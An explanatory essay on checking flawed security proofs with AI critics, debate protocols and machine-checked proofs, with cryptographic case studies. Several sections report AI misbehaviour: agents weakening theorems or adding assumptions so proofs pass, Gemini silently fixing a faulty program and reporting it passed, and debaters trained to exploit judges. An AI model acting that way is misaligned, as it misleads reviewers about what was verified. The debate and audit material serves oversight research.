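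The table shows the best model's score for each kind of material. The F1 score measures how well a model separates sound work from flawed work, and 1 is perfect. In the last two rows, models and experts judged individual sentences.

| Material | Telling sound from flawed (best model, F1) | Naming the flaw (best model) | Naming the flaw (human experts) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical exam questions | 0.94 | 80% | 34% |
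| Graduate-level science | 0.80 | 69% | No human baseline |
| Problems that apply theorems | 0.87 | 87% | No human baseline |
| Arguments about whether a program is correct | 0.97 | 77% | 60% |
| Arguments with the right verdict but faulty reasons | Not scored | 40% | 26% |
| Surgery | 0.94 | 82% | 85% |
| Lojban | 0.90 | 87% | 87% |

These models date from 2024 and 2025, so newer ones would probably do better. But the medical figure makes them look slightly better than they are, because it compares them with one clinician, while several had helped establish the correct answers.

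Some models were much better at detecting that a solution was flawed than at identifying the flaw. On the science questions, GPT-4o told flawed solutions from sound ones about as well as Claude Opus 4 but was worse at identifying the error. A critic like that could do harm, because an expert who checks its objection to a flawed proof, finds the objection mistaken and looks no further will accept the proof with more confidence than before.

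Results were worst on arguments with correct conclusions but flawed reasoning. The best model identified the flaw in 40% of them and human experts did so in 26%, although the experts' low agreement suggests that some cases were ambiguous. OAEP's original proof had this kind of flaw when applied to RSA.

Recchia and colleagues also gave one model, o3, the correct solution to each science question alongside the flawed one. It then named the first error 79% of the time, compared with 69% for the best model that saw only the flawed solution. Reviewers of a new security proof seldom have a correct version to compare it with.

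A good critique also needs a judge who checks it. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) had one model answer programming problems or visual puzzles, a critic agree or object, and a weaker model judge whether the answer was right. In three of the five combinations of models they tested, adding the critic raised the judge's score by 7 to 16 points, mainly because the judge accepted fewer wrong answers. In the other two, the critic made no difference.

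The critics in the two unsuccessful combinations were no better than the judges at spotting wrong answers, and the judges checked less themselves when they had a critic. One judge worked through the problem in 67% to 82% of its correct verdicts without a critic, but in only 16% to 31% with one. It tended to summarize the critic's opinion instead. Five combinations are too few for a general rule, and the tests used only answers that a program could check. Still, a hurried human expert might also rely on a fluent critique instead of checking the work.

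Elasky and colleagues let the critic and the answer's author keep arguing, but nearly all of the gain came from the critic's first message. For experts with little time, reading one critique from a capable and independent model may be a better use of that time than following a long exchange.

### Debate over a single step

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed having two AI models argue for opposite answers to a question. A human judge who could not settle the whole question then rules on the narrow point where the models disagree.

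An expert who needs ten minutes to check each step of a 1,024-step proof would take about 170 hours, or a month of full-time work, to check all of it. In a debate, one model defends the proof and another attacks it. The defender splits the proof in half and claims that both halves are correct. The attacker picks the half that it claims contains an error, and the defender splits that half again. After ten rounds, one step remains, and the expert spends ten minutes checking it to decide the winner. Doubling the length of the proof adds one round to the debate, but the expert still checks only one step.

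Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, prove a precise version of this result. Alice writes down the result of every step in a computation, Bob names one that he says is wrong, and the judge checks only that one. If the computation has s steps, the judge needs to read at most

log₂ s + 3

bits, the yes-or-no units of information. For about a million steps (2²⁰), this is 23 bits. The judge reads 20 to learn which step Bob disputes and three to see its result and two inputs.

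The theorem assumes that the debaters have unlimited ability and that the judge never makes a mistake. The verdict depends on a single check, so a real judge who gets 10% of disputed steps wrong will decide 10% of such debates wrongly. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) allows for human error in a related setting, where a person questions one model. Its guarantees depend on how often a check passes a false claim and how often the person carries out the check incorrectly. Anyone who applied them to security proofs would have to measure both rates.

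Experts should be much better at judging a disputed step than at finding an error in a whole paper, so the estimated 20% to 35% catch rate is probably far too low an estimate of how often they would catch errors in a debate. But experts can still misjudge a flawed step after it is pointed out to them. In the experiment with the calculus proof, most mathematicians who had accepted the argument still accepted it after seeing the objection.

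Debate also relies on Bob to find the error. In most experiments, both debaters have been copies of the same model, so Bob may miss the same errors as Alice. If he does, the 40 flaws that the panel missed in the illustrative example would go unnoticed in the debate too, because Bob would never raise them and the expert would never check them.

### When neither debater can find the flaw

Sometimes a debater knows that an argument is wrong but can't say where. In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano describe tests with human debaters and judges in which a dishonest debater could often construct an argument with a fatal error that was very hard to find. They call this the obfuscated-argument problem.

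For example, let x be the product of two very large primes, and suppose Alice claims that x is prime. She divides the numbers between 1 and x into ranges and claims that none of them contains a factor of x. Bob can run a quick test that shows x is not prime, so he knows one of her claims is false. But he would have to find a factor to keep choosing the right range as she divides it further, and no known method can do that in a reasonable time on an ordinary computer. If he chooses a range without a factor, Alice wins. Bob could show the judge the quick test in this case, but he may have no such alternative in other disputes.

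The attack on XLS left cryptographers in a similar position, although nobody had set out to obscure anything. They knew the theorem was false before they knew which step of the proof was wrong. If a debate about XLS had ended with one disputed step, the wrong side could have won.

One remedy is for Alice to write out the whole argument in steps that a person could check, so that Bob can search the complete text for the error. But *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains that this version can be too long for an AI system to produce, even when there is a short version that another AI system could follow.

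*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) instead changes who has to find the mistake. Alice, the prover, still divides her claim into smaller ones. Bob, the estimator, now gives a probability that each is true instead of choosing which to attack. Alice must then choose one and say whether his estimate is too high or too low. They repeat this with smaller and smaller claims until a human judge settles the last one. If Alice is right about the direction of Bob's error, she earns points in proportion to its size. If she is wrong, she loses points.

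A simplified round shows why this helps. Alice divides a false claim into three parts, one of which is false, and neither debater can tell which. Bob gives each part a 2/3 chance of being true. Alice chooses one and says that his estimate is too low. Two times in three the part is true and she gains 1/3 of a point, but one time in three it is false and she loses 2/3. On average she gains

(2/3 × 1/3) − (1/3 × 2/3) = 0.

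Alice can't gain points from an error she can't locate. If she knew which parts were true, she would gain 1/3 of a point every time. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that Bob can always find estimates that Alice can't reliably beat, using only moderately more computation than she does. But the computation he needs includes a factor of 2³ᵠ for q parts per round, which is 512 for three parts and about a billion for ten.

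The method protects against false arguments at the price of rejecting some true ones. For an honest Alice to win, three conditions must hold:

- She must be able to answer every smaller claim correctly, including any that come up later.
- Her argument must be stable, so that small doubts about the parts create only a small doubt about the whole. Formally, if each part has a chance of at most ε of being wrong, the conclusion must have a chance of at most ρε, for some modest number ρ.
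- The human judge must be right about the last claim.

Requiring stability is reasonable when a conclusion rests on many separate pieces of evidence. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a drug that two-thirds of studies find effective. A few flawed studies would not change the majority, and ρ is 4 regardless of the number of studies.

Mathematical proofs fit this condition less well, because a single false step can invalidate the whole proof. If a claim needs all q of its parts, the small doubts can add up, and ρ is as large as q. For the proof with 1,024 steps, split in half ten times, ρ is 2 in every round. The theorem guarantees an honest Alice an average reward of only 1/ρ¹¹, or 1/2,048, when the largest possible error in Bob's final estimate is worth a full point. Training a model on such a weak signal would be difficult, so the method may suit a broad case for a system's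 safety better than a long chain of deductions.

According to a footnote in the prover-estimator debate paper, the main theorem in an earlier preprint was wrong because of how it defined stability. That definition used the probability of each part given the others, and the corrected one uses the probability of each part taken alone. The last three of the paper's six authors found and fixed the error. Like the flaw in OAEP's proof, it came from choosing between two similar definitions.

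### Experiments with people and weaker models as judges

In early experiments, debate helped judges who could not see the evidence. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023), judges answered questions about a story they had not read. They were right 84% of the time when two human debaters quoted from the story, compared with 74% when they heard only one adviser, who might be arguing for the wrong answer. AI debaters produced no such gain (78% with debate and 80% with a single adviser), partly because the models quoted less useful evidence. A reviewer of a proof has the complete text, so the benefit of more quotations might not carry over.

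The largest recent test with people is *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), in which 507 participants without relevant expertise chose between two statements about little-known scientific or technical topics. About half began with a mistaken general belief about their topic. Reading a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%. Questioning a single AI adviser did not improve accuracy (51.3% before, 48.8% after).

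An accuracy of 57.6% is still poor when guessing would give 50%. Combining several people's verdicts, weighted by confidence, raised it to 65.3%. Small-group discussion after the debate did not improve accuracy. The most confident 28% of judgments were right 75% of the time, so a review process could accept those and send the rest to someone more expert, although one in four of the accepted verdicts would still be wrong.

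Weaker AI models gained less consistently from the same debates. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.8% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though that drop could be due to chance. Expanding the panels from three AI judges to seven brought no significant improvement.

Discussion among AI judges also tended to produce agreement instead of accuracy. In panels of seven copies of one model, minority judges who were right abandoned their view 16.5% of the time, while minority judges who were wrong corrected theirs only 8.6% of the time. In panels that mixed different models, the pattern reversed, with rates of 11.1% and 27.8% respectively. *SLMJury* also found that no discussion among its judges beat the strongest participant working alone. It seems safer to collect separate verdicts before reviewers see one another's opinions.

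Training could make debaters more useful or more misleading. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), Kenton and colleagues found that models trained through debate exploited grading errors less than models trained on ordinary AI feedback. But Carro and colleagues note another study in which debate training improved mathematical reasoning and also taught the debaters to exploit the judge's weaknesses.

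None of these experiments had specialists judge steps of a security proof. They suggest that debate can improve a weak judge's verdict, but laypeople improved far too little to replace experts.

### Flaws that an expert could have settled quickly

Several of the flaws were hard to notice but would have been quick to check once someone pointed them out. The GCM proofs rested on a false lemma, which a single counterexample could refute. For RSA screening, an expert would only have needed to check whether the definition allowed repeated messages. In a debate over OCB2, Bob could have challenged the claim that the scheme always obeys the lemma's two rules. Alice would have had to defend the claim for decryption as well as encryption, and the expert could then have compared how the scheme treats the same position in messages of different lengths.

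Debate needs different rules to catch a missing argument like the one in OAEP's proof. Bob could easily have pointed out that nobody had proved the implication between the two properties, but Shoup needed an elaborate construction to show that the general argument could not work. If Bob has to prove a step false, he may lose even though Alice has no proof of the step. The rules should make Alice support every step that Bob questions, as prover-estimator debate does when Bob gives a step a low probability.

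Narrowing the HMAC dispute to one step would not have settled it, because the two sides disagreed about what the theorem meant in practice. Irving and colleagues foresaw a related difficulty, that some arguments depend on concepts the judge can't understand. The HMAC dispute would have posed this difficulty for a judge who didn't know the non-uniform model.

In the Bluetooth case, whether a debate would expose the flaw depends on the question the debaters are given. Alice could rightly win a debate about whether Lindell's theorem followed from his model, even though the devices were insecure. If the question were whether the pairing method in the Bluetooth specification was secure, Bob could point to the coordinates missing from the owner's check, and an engineer with the specification could confirm the omission in minutes.

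## Do machine-checked proofs remove the need for expert review?

Even in a well-run debate, someone has to find the weak step and a person has to judge it. A proof checker is a program that verifies every step of a proof written in a formal language, so no error in the reasoning should survive. But it cannot check whether the theorem describes the system people use, so an expert still has to judge that.

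### What a proof checker guarantees

An author writes the definitions, the theorem and the proof in a language such as Lean, Rocq or EasyCrypt, which specializes in security proofs. The checker accepts the proof only if every step, even an obvious one, follows from the definitions, the stated assumptions and earlier steps. *ProsaBuddy* (Liu, Ren and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from real-time scheduling, the study of whether a computer will finish its tasks by fixed deadlines. A job that the computer is working on at a given moment isn't finished yet. A person sees this at once, but the Rocq proof needs several lines of commands.

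A proof checker verifies that a theorem has been proved, but not that the theorem describes what people want. *SWE-Proof* (Ma, Mikek and colleagues, 2026) formally specifies a fix for a plotting program that cut off parts of its charts. The specification requires the frame of the chart to contain every point, and each of the four sides to touch a point. Without the second condition, a program that drew an enormous frame around a tiny chart would also satisfy the specification, and a checker would accept a proof that it did. This would be a specification gap, and noticing it takes someone who knows what the chart should look like.

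Of the five famous errors discussed earlier, a checker would probably have stopped three:

- For OCB2, it would have demanded a proof that the scheme obeys the lemma's two rules during decryption as well as encryption, and no such proof exists.
- For OAEP, the two versions of "plaintext aware" would have been separate definitions, so a proof about one could not have stood in for the other.
- For RSA screening, the proof would have had to cover batches with repeated messages.

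A proof checker would also have rejected the false lemma about GCM. But it could have accepted Lindell's theorem about Bluetooth and Bellare's theorem about NMAC, because the problem in each case was how the theorem related to practice.

### Dilithium: a gap found during formalization

The signature scheme Dilithium uses a technique called Fiat–Shamir with aborts. To sign a message m, the signer creates a random value w, hashes w and m together to get a challenge c, and computes a response z. If z would reveal information about the secret key, the signer discards it and starts again with a new w.

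The security proof needs a reduction that can produce signatures without the secret key. The reduction generates a matching commitment w, challenge c and response z, then sets the hash of w and the message m to c. The attacker should not notice, because the proof treats hash values as random. But the published proofs set hash values this way only for successful signing attempts, whereas a real signer also hashes the values from failed ones. The hash function in the reduction is therefore slightly biased toward challenges that lead to safe responses. The bias should be small, but a proof has to show how small, and the published proofs did not account for it.

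*Fixing and Mechanizing the Security Proof of Fiat-Shamir with Aborts and Dilithium* reports a gap that Barbosa, Barthe and colleagues found in a 2018 proof by Kiltz, Lyubashevsky and Schaffner while trying to formalize a variant of it. Kiltz and his coauthors confirmed the gap, which seemed to have no simple fix. A 2012 proof by Lyubashevsky had the same gap, so it had gone unnoticed for about eleven years, although the 2012 bound was loose enough to remain correct. Another team found the gap independently at about the same time, apparently without a proof checker, so careful reading could also reveal it.

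The new proof gives a weaker bound than the 2018 paper claimed, but Dilithium's parameters leave enough margin to absorb the loss. Lee (2023) announced on NIST's mailing list in March that the parameters could stay the same. Lee also warned that many other papers used the technique, and encouraged their authors to check their work.

The repair took ten authors, who wrote a machine-checked proof of about 6,000 lines and several thousand more lines of general libraries that other projects can reuse. One difficulty was that the signer may need any number of attempts, so parts of the argument have infinitely many steps. The team had to prove that the small losses from these steps add up to a finite total.

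The machine-checked proof covers only attackers with ordinary computers, because EasyCrypt could not yet handle the quantum version. That is a serious limit for a scheme meant to resist quantum computers. The two versions share most of their structure, so the check makes an error in the quantum proof less likely, but people still have to verify that proof by hand.

Barbosa and colleagues argue that the gap would have been found earlier if anyone had formally verified one of the affected papers. This is plausible, since they found it that way themselves. But their proof relies on a then-recent addition to EasyCrypt, a method for reasoning about the expected number of attempts, so an earlier team would have had a harder job.

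### SPHINCS+: a machine check of a repaired proof

Human readers found the flaw in the SPHINCS+ security proof, and formal verification came afterwards. SPHINCS+ builds signatures out of hash functions. In one of its components, a Winternitz one-time signature, the signer hashes a secret value repeatedly to form a chain and makes the end of the chain public. A signature reveals a value partway along the chain. Anyone can hash that value forward to check that it leads to the public end, but a forger would have to go backward.

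A 2019 proof was meant to turn such a forger into a program that finds two different inputs with the same hash. The program already has one input, so it needs the forger to return a different one. The proof included an argument that this was likely, but Hülsing and Kudinov (2022), in *Recovering the tight security proof of SPHINCS+*, explain that the argument does not apply to inputs that are themselves outputs of the hash function, which include every value in a chain after the first.

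Kudinov, Kiktenko and Fedorov, of the Russian Quantum Center and the company QApp, had reported the flaw in 2020, during NIST's competition. In *Security analysis of the W-OTS+ signature scheme* (2020), they discussed it in detail and gave a new proof for the one-time signature on its own. Nobody turned the flaw into an attack. An older proof for SPHINCS+ still held, but it was too loose to justify the scheme's parameters.

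Hülsing and Kudinov restored a tight proof without changing SPHINCS+. Their proof relies on the fact that the scheme uses the one-time signature only on values generated by the signer, not on values chosen by an attacker. The reduction can therefore prepare the public key after the values to be signed are fixed, so it no longer needs the faulty argument. The new bound is weaker than the old claim by a factor that is usually 16. For example, a bound of 2¹²⁸ steps under the old theorem would become 2¹²⁴ under the new one.

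In their paper, they thank a reader for pointing out wrong bounds in an earlier version. They also describe tight proofs for such schemes as extremely complex, error-prone and hard to verify, and call for formal verification as the next step.

In *A Tight Security Proof for SPHINCS+, Formally Verified*, Barbosa, Dupressoir and colleagues machine-checked the proof using EasyCrypt. They first rewrote the whole handwritten proof in much more detail, as separate modules. One part of the argument compares four attack scenarios at once. As far as they knew, nobody had formalized such a comparison in EasyCrypt, so they developed a technique for it and tested it on a simpler theorem. They saved some work by reusing a machine-checked proof about the one-time signature from an earlier project on XMSS, a related standard whose proof had contained similar faulty reasoning. They don't report how many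 hours the work took.

The two projects also show how few people do this work. Hülsing helped repair the SPHINCS+ proof, then helped formalize that proof and the Dilithium proof. Manuel Barbosa also worked on both formalizations.

The finished theorem shows that SPHINCS+ is secure if its hash functions have certain properties, but someone still has to estimate how hard those properties are to break. Do, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) note in *A tight security analysis of the FIPS-205 standard (SLH-DSA)* that the tight estimates depended on an unproved conjecture, while the fully proven ones were much looser. They set out to remove this dependence. A user who hears that a machine has checked the proof could easily miss that the security estimates rested partly on a conjecture.

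A proof about a scheme also doesn't guarantee that software implements it correctly. In *Completing the Chain*, Barbosa, Dupressoir and colleagues (2026) present a verified implementation of XMSS, the first for a hash-based signature scheme to be linked to a machine-checked security proof. They transcribed the internet standard into EasyCrypt and proved that their code follows the transcription, but a person still has to compare the transcription with the standard.

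### An automated proof of Full Domain Hash

At Crypto 2006, researchers presented an automatic proof of the security of Full Domain Hash, the signature scheme in the worked example at the start. The proof seemed to reproduce Bellare and Rogaway's reduction, but Koblitz and Menezes report that when Koblitz compared the two, he found that the automatic proof established less.

The automated proof did not simulate the exchange with the forger, the step where Bellare and Rogaway's reduction loses a factor of q. Koblitz and Menezes say that it formalized an intuitive argument that most theorists would call heuristic. The automated proof has the same factor for an unrelated reason, which is that f might be easier to invert at some points than at others. Koblitz and Menezes also doubt that the method could be adapted to give Coron's better bound for RSA, and they consider its probability model unsuitable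 if a noticeable share of keys are weak.

The criticism is that someone who saw the familiar scheme and the familiar factor q could think a computer had confirmed the original proof. None of these objections involves a logical mistake by the program. The theorem prover also used 14,800 lines of code to automate an argument that takes four short steps on paper.

The main complaint applies less to later tools. The Dilithium proof in EasyCrypt does simulate the attacker's requests for signatures, and its bound matches the one in the pen-and-paper proof. The 2006 case is still a good reason to compare a formal theorem with the one it is supposed to confirm, including where each factor in the bound comes from.

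### TLS 1.3: a case that the models left out

The web security protocol TLS 1.3 lets two computers that already share a secret key use it to recognize each other. Each identifies the other by checking that it has the key. This check can fail when a computer acts as both client and server, because it holds the key in both roles. *Selfie* (Drucker and Gueron, 2019) showed that an attacker could trick such a computer into connecting to itself instead of to the other computer.

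This surprised people because experts had analyzed TLS 1.3 unusually thoroughly during its design. They had analyzed its shared-key mode both by machine and by hand. Bhargavan, Blanchet and Kobeissi used two tools: ProVerif, which treats encryption as unbreakable and searches possible message exchanges for an attack, and CryptoVerif, which produces arguments closer to ordinary security proofs. Koblitz and Menezes also mention another automated analysis and a set of handwritten proofs, and report that Drucker and Gueron explained the gaps in both.

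| Analysis | Method | Why it missed the problem |
|---|---|---|
| Bhargavan and colleagues, with ProVerif | Machine | Accepted a client that authenticated itself as correct |
| Bhargavan and colleagues, with CryptoVerif | Machine, with human guidance | Assumed that only one client and one server share each key |
| Another automated analysis | Machine | Model did not cover this case |
| Proofs of the shared-key handshake | By hand | Model did not cover this case |

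*Selfie's Reflections on Formal Verification for TLS 1.3* (2019), a blog post by a coauthor of that work, explains the first two failures. The coauthor admits that the CryptoVerif model inadvertently included a protection that was missing from the standard. This is the same kind of mismatch as in the Bluetooth proof. The oversight was also shared, since people who used four different methods had all failed to consider that a client might talk to itself.

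The post nevertheless defends the formal analyses. Its author argues that the attack has little practical effect, because a client that receives its own messages will usually treat them as corrupt and end the session. The analyses focused on much more damaging attacks on earlier versions of TLS and ruled out whole classes of them. Each paper also stated which exchanges and attacks it covered, and none claimed to rule out this one.

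This defense is fair to the researchers, but it doesn't help a reader who hears only that TLS 1.3 has been formally verified. That reader needs to know what the model leaves out. *TLS 1.3 modelled in Tamarin*, the documentation for another model of the protocol, sets the model beside the text of the standard and marks the sections it omits, such as the one on alerts. An expert can check such a list fairly quickly, but it won't reveal an unstated assumption like the one about who holds the key.

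### Proofs written by AI agents

AI systems now write many formal proofs, including those that came with nearly half of OpenAI's 722 manuscripts. Anyone who relies on such a proof has to know that the agent proved the theorem it was given. Liu and colleagues, whose agents write Rocq proofs about scheduling, warn that an agent might change the theorem, weaken a definition or add an unproved assumption, and Rocq could still accept the file.

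Their system, ProsaBuddy, therefore audits every proof that an agent declares finished:

1. Rocq must accept the file, with no part of the proof left open.
2. The proof may contain only commands that advance it or look up information.
3. Everything outside the proof must match a copy saved before the agent started, except for imports from two approved libraries.

The agents cannot edit the approved libraries, and the audit runs separately so that changes an agent makes to its own environment do not affect the result. The audit is deliberately strict and may reject some valid proofs. Its designers have not formally verified it.

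This protects the original theorem, but a person has to state that theorem correctly. Liu and colleagues translated the 24 test theorems from research papers and a textbook by hand. Ma and colleagues tested what happens when the AI system has to write the formal statement too. They gave Claude Opus 4.8 500 real requests to fix or change software. Without formal methods, its code passed the hidden tests for 85% of the requests. It did no better when it also had to write a specification and prove that its code met it. When Ma and colleagues supplied a correct specification, its success rate rose to 95%.

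Only 56% of the specifications that the model wrote passed an audit. The most common fault, found in 42.5% of them, was leaving out part of the behavior that the request called for. The specifications were usually correct about the behavior they did describe. Similarly, the TLS models were accurate about the exchanges they covered but omitted one that mattered.

The auditors in this study were also language models, so the 56% is an estimate. But their verdicts were related to whether the software fixes worked. Of the specifications the model wrote while trying to fix the software, 92% failed the audit when the fix was wrong, compared with 51% when the fix passed the tests. Ma and colleagues stress that nothing can guarantee that a formal specification matches an intention stated in ordinary language.

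Researchers have found ways to test a specification. A good one should reject the original faulty program and most versions of the correct program with a single operation changed. Cryptographers could similarly apply a new security definition to schemes they know are broken. If one of those schemes meets the definition, the definition is too weak. This would take much less time than reading a proof, but it only works if somebody thinks of the right example, which for TLS 1.3 would have been a client talking to itself.

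*Interactive theorem proving is not adversarially robust*, an essay by experienced proof engineers, describes a simple case of an AI system checking the wrong thing. They gave an early version of Gemini a deliberately faulty sorting program and asked for a test. Gemini corrected the program while writing the test, then reported that the program had passed. That result was true only of the corrected program. The essay uses the phrase "lies, damned lies, and proofs" to sum up its broader argument that people can mislead themselves with valid proofs, just as they can with accurate statistics.

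The essay also warns against trusting a formal proof that is almost finished. It describes a computer scientist who believed he had solved a major mathematical problem because Lean accepted most of his proof and only a few errors remained. A programmer can often fix the last few errors by slightly changing what the program does, but someone proving a theorem can't change the theorem, so the remaining errors may mean that the theorem is false.

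### Bugs in the checkers

Proof checkers have bugs, as other programs do. The most serious are those that let a checker accept a proof of a contradiction, because any statement follows from a contradiction. The developers of Agda, a proof assistant popular with some mathematicians and computer scientists, keep a public list of such bugs. By the essay's count, the list had 83 entries, 74 closed and nine still open.

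That number doesn't mean that 83 published theorems are wrong, because an ordinary proof is unlikely to depend on an obscure bug by accident. The essay could not identify a case in which such a bug had helped an AI system mislead someone. It predicts that the risk will grow as more capable systems work under pressure to get their proofs accepted, because training could reward a system for any proof that passes, whatever the reason.

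Designers limit the danger by using a small core program, called a kernel, to accept or reject the finished proof, however complicated the tools that produced it. One Lean user commented on the essay that they knew of no holes in Lean's kernel and that the weaknesses were in the software around it. Another comment mentioned a newer Lean checking tool that is meant to withstand deliberate deception.

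To trust the results of ProsaBuddy's audit, a user has to rely not only on the Rocq kernel but also on the compiler, the approved libraries, the permitted proof commands, the tool that reads the file's structure, and the audit program. An error in any of the others could let an invalid proof through even if the kernel were perfect. Checking important proofs with a second, independently written program would reduce this risk. Even so, bugs in checkers are probably a much smaller danger than wrong statements. Published cryptography contains several wrong or incomplete models, but none of its well-known failures came from a faulty kernel.

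### How much expert time this could save

The best argument for machine-checked proofs is that an expert can read the theorem and its definitions and skip the proof. The Dilithium proof has about 6,000 lines, and nobody has to read most of them to know the steps are valid.

An example with invented numbers shows how large the benefit could be. Suppose 12 of 100 proofs are flawed, nine because of a false step and three because the theorem doesn't match the real system. An expert needs five days to read a proof and has a one-third chance of catching a flaw of either kind. Reading all 100 takes 500 days and leaves eight flawed proofs among the 96 that pass, or about 8%. If a checker rejects the nine with false steps, and the expert spends half a day on each remaining theorem and catches one of the three mismatches, the work takes about 46 days. That leaves two flawed proofs among the 90 that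 pass, or about 2%.

But Browning and colleagues missed mistakes in their own Lean translations, which suggests that the expert might do worse than one-third on theorems. Statements aren't always short, either. Liu and colleagues report that the theorems in a standard set of mathematics competition problems take up at most 20 lines each, while a scheduling theorem with all its definitions and assumptions often takes several hundred. A definition of security for a protocol like TLS can also be long. Experts can save time by agreeing on a shared library of definitions and checking it once, but an error in the library would affect every proof that uses it.

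The main obstacle to machine-checking used to be the work of writing formal proofs, which AI has reduced. Liu and colleagues estimate that formalizing the proofs in one scheduling paper can take several weeks, even for someone moderately familiar with the tools. The AI system ProsaBuddy proved 17 of their 24 test theorems, while the best of five other systems proved three. Using up the computing allowance for one theorem usually took three to five hours.

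These figures come from scheduling, so they don't show how much time AI would save on a security proof. The savings depend heavily on what people have already formalized. Without access to most of the existing scheduling library, ProsaBuddy proved only 12 of the 24 theorems. Its designers say it can't prove theorems that require many new definitions. A field just starting to formalize its work would need experts to write those definitions, or at least to check them.

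### Claims that have no formal language

Mathematicians, cryptographers, programmers and chip designers can state many of their central claims in a formal language, but doctors, experimental biologists and economists mostly can't. A checker could confirm the statistical calculations in a drug trial, but no accepted formal language expresses the claim that the drug is safe for the patients who will take it. That claim depends on who took part in the trial, how the researchers measured side effects and whether future patients will resemble the participants.

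Machine-checked proofs would not remove the need for expert review of most claims about how AI systems behave. Researchers can prove that a small program meets a specification, but they have no agreed formal definition of an honest answer or a harmless plan. If they chose a definition and proved that a system met it, experts would still have to judge whether the definition matched what people mean by "honest" or "harmless".

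Engineering falls in between. In the essay on theorem proving, the example is software that controls a nuclear reactor. Engineers could prove that the software responds correctly to each sensor reading. To prove that the reactor stays safe, they would also have to describe how its temperature and other conditions change. The more of the reactor they described, the longer the statement would become, and nuclear engineers would have to review the description as carefully as they would have reviewed the software. Sometimes nobody knows enough to write the description. Rowhammer, a weakness in memory chips, showed that ordinary computer hardware can behave differently from what its users had assumed.
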